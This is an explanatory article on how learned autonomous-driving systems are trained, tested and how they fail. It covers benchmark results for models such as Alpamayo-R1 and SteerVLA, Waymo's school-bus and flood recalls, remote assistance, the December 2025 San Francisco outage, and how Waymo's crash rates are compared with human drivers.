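Reinforcement learning adds practice, which at Waymo means simulated driving with rewards and penalties. Nvidia's method is simpler. The model generates a group of answers for each recorded scene, a formula gives each answer a reward *r*, and training subtracts the group's average from that reward, *A* = *r* − *r̄*. Answers that score above the average become more likely, and those below it less likely. After Nvidia added a penalty for unsafe paths to its other rewards, the rate of close encounters with other road users was 3.7%, compared with 6.9% after imitation alone.

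Practice also helps with recovering from mistakes, a known weakness of imitation. Expert drivers seldom get into bad positions, so recordings of them contain few examples of getting out. Gao and colleagues trained SteerVLA on expert driving and found that it recovers poorly after a mistake such as changing lanes too early.

None of these mechanisms guarantees the right response to a particular new event. Imitation lowers the average error over the training scenes, but the error can still be very large in a scene unlike any of them. Reinforcement learning can't teach a response to an event the simulator never produces, and it will teach the wrong response if the reward formula scores the event wrongly. The software also doesn't reliably signal when it can't handle a scene. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the imitation-trained Alpamayo-R1 approached a set of construction barriers while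 its text described a straightforward drive behind a red car.

The sceptic forecasts that extra training data will hardly reduce the last failures. Results from Wang and colleagues are consistent with that forecast but do not really test it. They trained a small model on different numbers of video segments and measured how far its paths were from those of human drivers. Going from 100,000 segments to 500,000 cut the error from 1.016 to 0.880 metres, or 13%. Quadrupling the data to 2 million segments cut it to 0.874 metres, or less than 1%. The second gain may have been small because they kept the model small and the amount of training fixed. In a separate comparison, a model with 14 times as many parameters had an 11% lower error. The figures are also averages over general driving, so they do not show how extra data affects the last failures.

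Rare events in the training data seem to matter more than the amount of data. Huang and colleagues trained one model on NAVSIM, a benchmark of mostly routine driving, and another on their own collection of rare scenes. On new rare scenes, the first scored 52.63 out of 100 and the second 64.98, though differences in sensors may explain part of the gap. When they capped the share of road-works clips in training at 20%, their best model's score fell from 73.09 to 68.12, but the cap also left it with less data overall. Both results fit what Ghosh and colleagues found at road works. Some of the apparent ability to handle unexpected events therefore comes from having collected similar events beforehand, which helps with road works but hardly at all with new kinds of events.

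### Results on rare scenarios

Several research groups have tested whether models do better in difficult scenes when they are trained on the reasons for driving decisions as well as the paths. The table gives their main results, with a comparable model in the third column.

| Test | Measure | Comparison model | Model trained with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, hard recorded scenes | distance from the human driver's path over 6 seconds, best of six attempts | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
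| Wang and colleagues, 75 hard simulated scenes | share of scenes in which the car left the drivable area | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| the same 75 scenes | share with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Gao and colleagues, 80 simulated routes | driving score out of 100 | 83.87 | 91.91 |
| Huang and colleagues, recorded rare scenes | planning score out of 100 | 64.98 | 73.09 |

**Alpamayo-R1** had by far the most training data, with 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries, and written reasons for 700,000 video segments. Its error of 0.868 metres makes it look somewhat more accurate than it is. The model proposes six paths for each scene and the measure counts only the one closest to what the human did, but a car can follow only one. In another test, the path the model rated most likely was about 2 metres off on average.

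The model left the drivable area in about eight of the 75 simulated 20-second scenes, compared with 13 for the version without reasons. That is a real improvement, but still a terrible rate for a car. The difference in close encounters was roughly one scene, well within the margin of error. The researchers excluded events after the car had strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded path, because the simulated images become unreliable there, so some of the worst driving may not have been counted. Nvidia has also put the model in a test car, which drove through city streets without human intervention, but the paper does not give the distance.

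**SteerVLA**'s driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The 80 routes come from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, and Gao and colleagues themselves chose which of its scenarios counted as long-tail. Their model's lead of 8 points over SimLingo, the strongest earlier system, comes almost entirely from three of the eleven scenario types:

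| Scenario | Routes | SimLingo | SteerVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 10 | 62.66 | 96.50 |
| Traffic accident | 10 | 68.91 | 86.33 |
| Blocked intersection | 5 | 76.86 | 100.00 |
| Yielding to an emergency vehicle | 5 | 70.00 | 76.00 |
| Other car runs a red light | 5 | 71.94 | 72.06 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 10 | 100.00 | 95.00 |

Construction zones alone account for more than half of the lead. In these three types, the car has to get past an obstruction, and an explicit description of the scene plausibly helps it work out how. The description made no difference when another car ran a red light, where fast reactions matter more, and the score for jaywalking pedestrians fell slightly. Each type has five or ten routes, so one bad run can change a score by several points. A system can also earn a high driving score and still fail often. SteerVLA scored 90.71 across all 220 routes,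 but the benchmark counted only 74% of its runs as successful.

**nuReasoning** contains 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each, mostly from Motional's test driving in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. A Gemini model searched the logs for difficult scenes, and human experts threw out the 18% of its choices that they judged not to be valid. A clip qualified only if the odd event changed what the car had to do. The score for a five-second path is

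avoids at-fault collisions × stays on the road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × likeness to the human driver)

The safety terms multiply the rest of the score, so a path that scores zero on either one scores zero overall. Half of the rest depends on how closely the path resembles one recorded driver's, so a safe path that differs from it loses points. A later Nvidia model, Alpamayo-1.5, scored 50.45 when Huang and colleagues ran it without training it on their data. It avoided collisions about as well as several models trained on the data, and scored lower mainly because its paths were less like the human driver's. The result shows that the model drives differently from Motional's drivers, but is poor evidence that it drives more dangerously.

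Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of training on reasons separately from the effect of generating them while driving, which Nvidia's comparison does not do. Training on reasons raised the score by 8 points, even though the model generated no text while driving. In a version trained only on driving decisions, generating the text while driving made each plan about 8.5 times slower, at 1.7 seconds, and lowered the score slightly, from 70.91 to 70.23. If this holds more widely, the benefit comes from what the network learns from explanations during training, and a car need not generate them while driving.

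Waymo has released its own long-tail dataset, WOD-E2E, with 22.3 hours of driving and no labels for objects or reasons. The company used it for a competition in 2025, which was won by Poutine, a vision-language-action model refined with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues cite the win as evidence that such models excel in rare scenes, but it shows only that Poutine beat the other entries, not how safely any of them would drive.

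### Why a good predicted path may not mean safe driving

Tests on recordings, like nuReasoning's, are open-loop. The software proposes a path, the test compares it with the recording, and the next scene comes from the recording regardless. In a real car, a small error puts the vehicle slightly out of position, so the next camera image differs a little from anything in the training data. This makes a larger error more likely, and errors can compound. A closed-loop test includes this effect because each new scene depends on how the car has moved.

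Even a closed-loop test can leave out how other road users respond to the car under test. In Nvidia's 75 simulated scenes, the other cars and the pedestrians repeat their recorded movements, so they can't brake or hesitate in response to a badly timed turn, as real drivers and pedestrians might. Waymo compares this kind of simulation to stepping into a video replay, and argues that useful simulation needs traffic that reacts.

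Average distance from a human path is also a crude measure of danger. A half-metre deviation towards an empty verge counts the same as one towards a cyclist. An average of 0.87 metres could come from a model that is off by about that much in every scene, or from one that is nearly perfect in nine scenes and 8 metres off in the tenth.

In Nvidia's own tests, the two kinds of result were only loosely connected. When Wang and colleagues changed how their model produces paths, the open-loop error fell by only 5%, but the distance the car drove in simulation between events that were its fault more than doubled, from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres. Adding reasons cut the open-loop error on hard scenes by 12%, but the distance between at-fault events barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres.

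Tests on short routes can also overstate how well a system drives. In *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026) added a collision-warning module to an existing end-to-end model. The modified model scored 86.97 on Bench2Drive, whose routes are about 150 metres long with one hazard each. It scored 5.07 on 20 long routes, about 250 kilometres in total, in a simulated town it had not trained on.

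Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because penalties add up over a longer route, but that doesn't explain the collisions. The system hit something 1.6 times per kilometre, or about eight times on each route before it finished or got stuck. The long routes are deliberately full of hazards, and the system is a research model with no commercial safety layer. Still, anyone who saw only the 86.97 would badly misjudge how it drives.

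### The dispute over pure end-to-end driving

Companies still disagree about design despite these results. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that Tesla, Wayve (a British developer) and Waabi are building end-to-end networks that they say are capable of humanlike reasoning. Wayve claims that a single network adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions. Wayve and Tesla also cite the Bitter Lesson, AI researchers' name for the observation that simple methods with more data and computing power have repeatedly outperformed systems that rely heavily on human design.

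Waymo rejected that view in August 2026. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that such networks, used on their own, don't meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates. He said that even the largest models still hallucinate, or produce confident falsehoods, and that a car can't undo a mistake the way a chatbot user can refresh an answer. Waymo also says that when a single network turns pixels directly into steering, engineers have trouble finding out why it did what it did. Dolgov had already called such a design "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". Thirumalai also criticized Tesla's reliance on cameras alone, because better AI can't make up for an object that the sensors never detected.

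Waymo has more driverless experience than any of these rivals and says it has tried their methods, so its view deserves weight. But the August post does not compare the two designs' crash rates, or even their simulation scores. Axios also points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends favor Waymo because of its head start. The company's road record shows that its whole package can work, including lidar, detailed maps and a restricted operational design domain, but it can't show which parts are indispensable.

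Understanding AI suspects that both sides exaggerate their differences. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and Waymo trains its modules that way too. Wayve's diagram of its supposedly single network includes a "safety expert sub-system". A company preparing such a network for driverless service will probably add parts it can test separately, even if it still markets the system as a single network.

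The strongest argument for the hybrid is that engineers can test its parts separately, given how hard it is to show that a learned system is safe. If Waymo's car mishandles the officer, engineers can check whether the encoder detected a person at all, and a regulator could ask how often it does. With a single network, they can only observe that the car went when it should have stopped. The advantage is partial, because Waymo's modules also pass each other learned numerical codes that nobody can read the way they would read a list of objects. The combined system could also fail even if every module passes its own test.

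The best planner in Ghosh and colleagues' tests combined learning with a rule-based safety mechanism. This is the closest thing to independent evidence, and it supports adding a check, at least for research planners. It doesn't establish that a single network could never be safe enough. Testing that would require running one without a human driver for many millions of miles and publishing its crashes.

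## How learned driving systems fail, and what their fallbacks catch

Waymo's hybrid system has driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody in the driver's seat, and federal filings and city hearings now describe in some detail how it has failed. Critics often call such failures unpredictable, a term that covers several different problems. A remedy for one may not help with another.

### What "unpredictable" can mean

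A learned system may react very differently to two nearly identical scenes. Suppose a network estimates the probability that a dark patch on the road is a solid object, and the car brakes hard if the estimate passes 50%. The car will brake for a patch rated 51% but not for one rated 49%, although the first may be only slightly darker. Every threshold has this effect, but a large network can make it worse because its estimate may jump after a change that a person would hardly notice. Engineers call this weakness brittleness. *The Surprising Brittleness of AI*, an essay on computer vision, applies the term more broadly to any algorithm that can't adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions.

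Phantom braking, in which a car brakes for no visible reason, may be an example. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, discussed it in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints of phantom braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. Those cars had human drivers, and a complaint doesn't establish what the software did, so the count can't provide a failure rate for robotaxis.

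A network can also be wrong without any sign of doubt. Many networks that classify objects turn a raw score *s* for each category into a probability *p* with the formula

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Suppose a network has only three categories, vehicle, pedestrian and debris, and scores an object 6, 2 and 1 on them. The formula gives a 97.6% probability that the object is a vehicle. The probabilities for the three categories must add up to 100%, even when the object is a loose horse. Developers can add an "unknown" category, but they need examples to train it, and their examples will leave out whatever they didn't think of. Broader training data might help, but Rahul Jain, who directs a centre for autonomy and AI at the University of Southern California, treats this as an open question in USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don’t Know What They Don’t Know*. He asks, for example, whether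 combining recordings from cars and pavement robots would produce a model that also works well in warehouses.

Parts that each work as intended can produce a bad result together. Engineers can test every feature separately and still miss these problems, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. A system with 50 features has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Learned parts make testing harder because retraining one changes what the others receive, often in ways no engineer chose.

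Finally, one fault can affect a whole fleet. If 1,000 cars each fail independently on one day in 1,000, the fleet averages one failure a day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is roughly one in 9 million. If the cars never fail separately, but a shared fault stops all of them on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but on that day the city has 1,000 stranded cars. An average per mile doesn't reveal this kind of common-cause failure. Shared software is the obvious source, but a fleet also shares its maps, its mobile network and the staff who answer its requests for help.

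### The arguments of Cummings and Koopman

Cummings argues that these weaknesses come from the technique rather than from one careless company. In her IEEE Spectrum essay, she wrote that every carmaker relying on computer vision and AI is susceptible to them, and that self-driving cars seemed to have rear-end collisions at about twice the rate of human-driven ones. She doubted experts' initial explanation, that human drivers were following too closely, because of reports of phantom braking. In a keynote talk, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, Cummings (2025) used Californian crash data from 2022 and 2023 to look again at cars struck from behind. She also covered perception failures, planning failures, and unexpected actions by other road users.

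*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), a brief from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists similar failures: hallucinations, poor handling of uncertainty, planning failures, and latent failure modes, which appear only under particular conditions.

Waymo now reports far fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark, and an optimist can add that crashes from 2022 and 2023 are a poor guide to software released in 2026. These points are a good reply to anyone who thinks Waymo's cars are dangerous on average. They don't rebut Cummings's claim about the technique, because a fleet can have blind spots and still crash less often than human drivers, who have different ones. The remaining disagreement is about how much harm a blind spot can do before the operator finds and removes it.

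In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks how anyone can be confident that a fault is gone when the operator says so, and whether people outside the company should help decide when its cars must stop running. One objection to stopping them is that, if robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, passengers who switch to ordinary taxis for a month will suffer some extra injuries. That objection is weaker when the pause covers only the hours and places where the fault occurs.

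### The school-bus failures

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on.

Waymo reported the cause of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to avoid impeding priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, the company released a version with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions, and deployed it widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstacle to the school bus. It then applied the older features and moved the car out of the way by driving past the bus.

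This failure came almost entirely from a bad interaction between the priority-vehicle features and the new predictions. The features had not caused this behaviour before August, and Waymo doesn't suggest that the new predictions were worse in general. Each part could have passed a test on its own. Only a test of the whole system at a stopped school bus was likely to reveal the fault, and cars meet that scene on ordinary school days.

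Waymo pointed out that no collisions resulted, and that the sensors and software for detecting people kept working while the cars passed the stopped school buses. Working detection reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because cameras and lidar can't detect a child through a bus. The law makes drivers wait because a child may step out too late for them to stop.

The earliest case Waymo knows of was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. On the same date in Atlanta, a Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front and down the left side of the bus, close to children getting off. News coverage of the Atlanta incident prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), investigators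 judged that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided on a hotfix, an update outside the normal release schedule, and installed it on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. On 2 December its safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and decided on a recall. The company filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, about three weeks after it had finished installing the hotfix.

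Local officials counted more than 12 incidents. The Austin school district recorded 19 after the start of the school year. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six more cases in Atlanta since May. Waymo's explanation can't account for any that happened before the August release.

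Austin's schools asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). It had not, and Austin's school police chief told CNN that the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment and declined (Wilkins, *Waymo’s Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*). Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. The district still logged at least one more violation after the updates.

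On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus, this time after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video (the NTSB is the federal board that investigates transport accidents). The bus had stopped on a five-lane street to pick up children. The Waymo car, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. Nobody crashed. Austin's schools reported another incident two days later, involving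 a bus on a special-needs route.

Waymo's November hotfix could hardly have prevented the 12 January incident. The hotfix was meant to stop the software from prioritizing getting out of a school bus's way over staying still. On 12 January the car did stay still, but it asked a human for help and moved after getting a wrong answer. The software was also at fault, because it should not have needed to ask on a clear morning when the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.

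In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman harshly criticizes Waymo's claim of a material improvement. He argues that a company can easily improve when it starts out ten times worse than it needs to be, and that the incidents continued anyway. He counts two failed fixes and thinks Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used the apps that track school buses to keep its cars away from them.

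It is hard to tell whether the cars were worse than human drivers. Koopman describes his comparison as a back-of-the-envelope analysis, and Waymo's filing mentions the human rate without stating it. At two million miles a week, the 12 citations work out to about one per 1.2 million miles, but if a car met a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles (an invented figure), that would be one citation for every 120 buses. A fair comparison needs the number of stopped school buses the cars met and the number of violations that nobody caught.

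In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to check whether Waymo's recall remedy had stopped its robotaxis from running school bus stop signs. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. NHTSA also wants to identify what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that NHTSA had closed its original investigation earlier that week. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

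The two statements are compatible if the later violations fell mostly between November 2025 and March 2026. Waymo's claim also makes it very probable that the rate of citations has fallen a long way, provided that the police and the cameras on the buses are as likely to catch violations as before. There are about 140 days of school term between April and early November, counting weekends. At the previous autumn's rate of 12 citations in 51 days, the cars would have received about 33. Even at a tenth of that rate, the chance of receiving none would be only about 4%, if citations arrive independently. But citations cover only the violations that somebody notices, and the figure comes from Waymo. The company also took until March, about six months after the first known case, to reach this point.

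### Slowing down, stopping and asking for help

When driving software can't handle a scene well, the mildest fallback is to slow down. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 23 metres to stop from 40 miles per hour needs about 6 metres from 20. Slowing down also gives the sensors more time to resolve an unclear object, though the car is still moving towards it.

The next fallback is a safe stop. Standards call the result a minimal risk condition. Some risk remains, and how much depends on where the car stops. A parking space is fine, but a junction or the entrance to a fire station is not. Developers rely on the safe stop whenever something else fails. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe if nobody answers a request for help, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Waymo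 has told US Senator Edward Markey that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose their connection to remote staff.

Remote assistance can get a stopped car moving again or prevent the stop. Waymo described how it works in a February 2026 letter to Markey. When a scene is ambiguous, the car sends a request, sometimes even when the software could proceed with confidence. An available agent answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to a pool to await another car's request. The tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. The software keeps driving in the meantime and can reject the agent's advice, though in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent replies.

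Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, and about 340 miles of driving per agent each hour. Roughly half the agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

Companies differ in how much they let remote staff do. The table draws on their letters to Senator Edward J. Markey and on *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the replies from seven companies.

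| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way transmission delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | give advice; prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, though this has never happened outside training | median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | give advice, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | not disclosed |
| Zoox | give advice | 333 ms at worst |
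| May Mobility | suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Aurora (trucks) | give advice | not disclosed |

Markey's office worries about these delays. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay would matter a great deal if someone were steering the car remotely. It matters much less when a remote agent is only giving advice, especially to a stopped car, because the agent takes far longer to understand the scene than the signal takes to arrive.

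All seven companies refused to reveal how often their cars ask for help. Waymo told Markey that the number is a trade secret, and that it is not material to judging the system because most requests resolve themselves and the rate per mile has fallen. The second argument has some merit, since a request made out of caution isn't a failure. But without the number, outsiders can't estimate how close the agents are to their limit. Even the average rate would not be enough, because agents who cope easily on a normal day may be overwhelmed by a sudden peak.

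The companies also claim that their software would reject dangerous advice, which Markey's office doubts because of the wrong "No" on 12 January. The software can refuse a suggested path if it detects a cyclist about to enter it. But when it asks whether a bus has active signals, it hasn't determined this itself, so it has little basis for overruling the answer. For questions like this, the doubt is justified, because the remote human replaces the software's judgement instead of adding a second safeguard.

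Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, concludes that a car isn't in autonomous mode when it "phones a friend." Waymo would reply that the software still controls the steering and brakes. Both descriptions are accurate, but who makes the decision matters more for safety than who steers. Cummings has a related worry from her years in military aircraft, where she saw miscommunication between pilots and computers cause accidents. She told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), "You're not sure who's in control."

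### How the San Francisco outage overwhelmed the fallback

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns. The company says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

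But a car at a dark traffic signal sometimes sent a request for a remote agent to confirm that it should go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. As the blackout continued into the evening, cars sent requests faster than agents could answer them, and some waited at junctions for a reply.

This kind of queue breaks down suddenly when requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. In an invented example, the agents can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. If demand rises by a third, to 120, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after 15 minutes 300 cars are waiting and every new request takes three minutes to reach an agent. The waiting cars also obstruct traffic and one another, which can set off more requests.

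Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, each lasting at least two minutes, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. A spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the area between noon and 11 pm, which means many of them must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, confuses stoppages with cars when it reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. There was about one stoppage for every four or five of the 7,000 successful crossings at dark signals.

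SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car manually. At least three cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The surge in requests from the cars had left them stuck, and it also slowed the hotline that the city needed to report them.

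Waymo was slow to disclose this. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a regulator's conference in January 2026, the company's representative said stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Waymo withheld the number of stoppages as a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded it for doing so.

Cummings told Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the event was "not an edge case," because California often loses power. Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills with city officials and, according to Fortune, regarded the breakdown as a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. That seems mostly right. A cautious rule that was sensible for one car became harmful when hundreds of cars followed it at once and depended on the same few people.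 This did not require a neural network to do anything strange. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, published a comment making a similar point. It said that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that remote assistance that treats every car separately may not be able to untangle them.

Waymo has since changed its software so that the company can alert the whole fleet to an outage, and the cars don't need to contact remote staff at each dark signal. This should prevent a repeat, but it also removes a check that the company once thought prudent. It doesn't help with other events that might confuse many cars at once, such as an earthquake or a mobile network failure. Having spare remote staff would help more generally. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Waymo told the city it had given its hotline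 dispatchers more training and begun to sort problems by urgency, but declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or a date for increasing its capacity.

### The flooded roads of spring 2026

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove into it.

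NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed on 6 May, covers 3,791 vehicles across two hardware and software generations. On faster roads, these cars might slow but not stop for a possibly impassable flood, and so risk losing control in the water. Perception and the first fallback, slowing down, had both worked, but the software didn't go on to stop the car when it should have. Slowing down is a good response when the car is unsure about a distant object, but not when it is unsure how deep the water is, because it can't find out without driving in.

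The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so this behaviour may have gone unnoticed for up to four years. The August 2025 release introduced the school-bus fault, so Waymo could look for the cause among recent changes. A weakness that has always been there can't be traced that way, and shows up only when a car happens to meet the conditions that trigger it.

Waymo didn't have a software repair ready. Within a day, it restricted where and when the cars could drive, using weather controls and changes to their maps, while it worked on a final remedy. Shrinking the operational design domain like this is fast and doesn't require anyone to understand the network's error. It does require a good forecast of where floods will form. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis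 from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so the April restrictions had evidently not been enough. (The same report covers the cars' repeated failures in construction zones.)

### Mistakes that human drivers also make

Human drivers make several of these errors too. In Austin on 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same school bus, three of them before the Waymo car had sent its question. Judged on that morning alone, the Waymo car did better than the drivers around it, because it stopped first and stayed stopped longer. People also drive into floods because they misjudge the depth, and dark traffic lights confuse them. Waymo blames most of the gridlock in San Francisco on the scale of the outage, and the city had asked residents to stay at home.

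But the causes are often different from those of human errors. A driver who passes a school bus is usually distracted, impatient or ignorant of the law. Very few would stop for the bus, watch children get off, and then drive past it out of consideration for the bus driver. Hundreds of motorists also wouldn't sit at dark junctions waiting for the same office to call them back. These failures are hard to anticipate with methods that work for people, such as a driving test. An examiner who sees a person stop correctly for a bus can usually assume that the person knows how to behave around buses, but the same assumption may not hold for a learned system.

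A large advantage of shared software over human drivers is that a company can correct a fault across its whole fleet faster than a road-safety campaign can change the habits of as many people. Waymo replaced the faulty version in all 3,067 cars in less than two weeks. But a routine software update had also introduced the fault to those cars a few weeks earlier.

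## Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Comparing a fleet's total harm with that of human drivers requires crash counts and miles driven for both, on comparable roads. Waymo publishes its own comparison on its Safety Impact Data Hub, a web page it updates every few months. In the edition with data to June 2026, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million rider-only miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which makes its rate 82% lower.

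Each of the four numbers in the calculation depends on choices about what to count, and some of those choices change the result by ten percentage points or more.

### Choosing an outcome and counting the crashes

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes of their automated cars. Until June 2025, it covered any contact that caused even slight damage. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Few human drivers would call the police about such a minor collision, so comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records would make its cars look much worse than they are.

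In its notes on changes to the hub, Waymo (2025) calls the benchmark for crashes with any damage the least trustworthy one available. It dropped that comparison after NHTSA changed its reporting rules. A company must now report a minor collision if its car hit another vehicle, but not if the other vehicle hit its car, and no human crash data follow the same rule.

Waymo therefore uses outcomes that are harder to overlook: a reported injury, an airbag going off in any of the vehicles, and a serious injury or death. It also counts injuries to pedestrians and people in other cars, and it includes crashes that were someone else's fault, which addresses Koopman's complaint about companies that count only the crashes they caused.

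Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, because police data also omit vehicles that were not hit. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an October 2025 crash that this rule excludes. A routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, and the car stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

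The rule applies equally to robotaxis and human drivers, but it biases the comparison in favour of robotaxis if they cause more of these crashes than people do. That might happen if robotaxis stop in odd places more often. The effect on the total is probably small. Understanding AI examined 78 crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, all of which caused an injury or set off an airbag. Only two of them involved no contact with the Waymo car.

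### Building the human benchmark

Waymo supplies the mileage for its own cars. For human drivers, it takes police-reported crashes and estimated mileage from state databases, and limits both to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways because it has driven too little on them for a comparison.

The human benchmark has to count the number of vehicles in crashes rather than the number of crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles is as bad as they are, but it would look twice as bad compared with one crash per 200 miles. For police-reported crashes in the United States in 2022, counting crashes instead of vehicles would have lowered the human rate from 3.3 to 1.9 per million miles.

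Waymo then makes two corrections that both raise the human rate. The first adjusts for location. Robotaxis drive mostly in dense districts, where people crash more often, so Waymo weights each small area of a city by the miles its own cars drive there. When it introduced this method in October 2024, the injury benchmark rose 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles.

The second correction is for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If so, the true number is the reported number divided by 0.68, which is 47% higher. Waymo applies this correction to injury crashes but not to airbag or serious-injury crashes, for which it has no estimate of under-reporting.

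The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals do not account for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

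### The interval on three serious crashes

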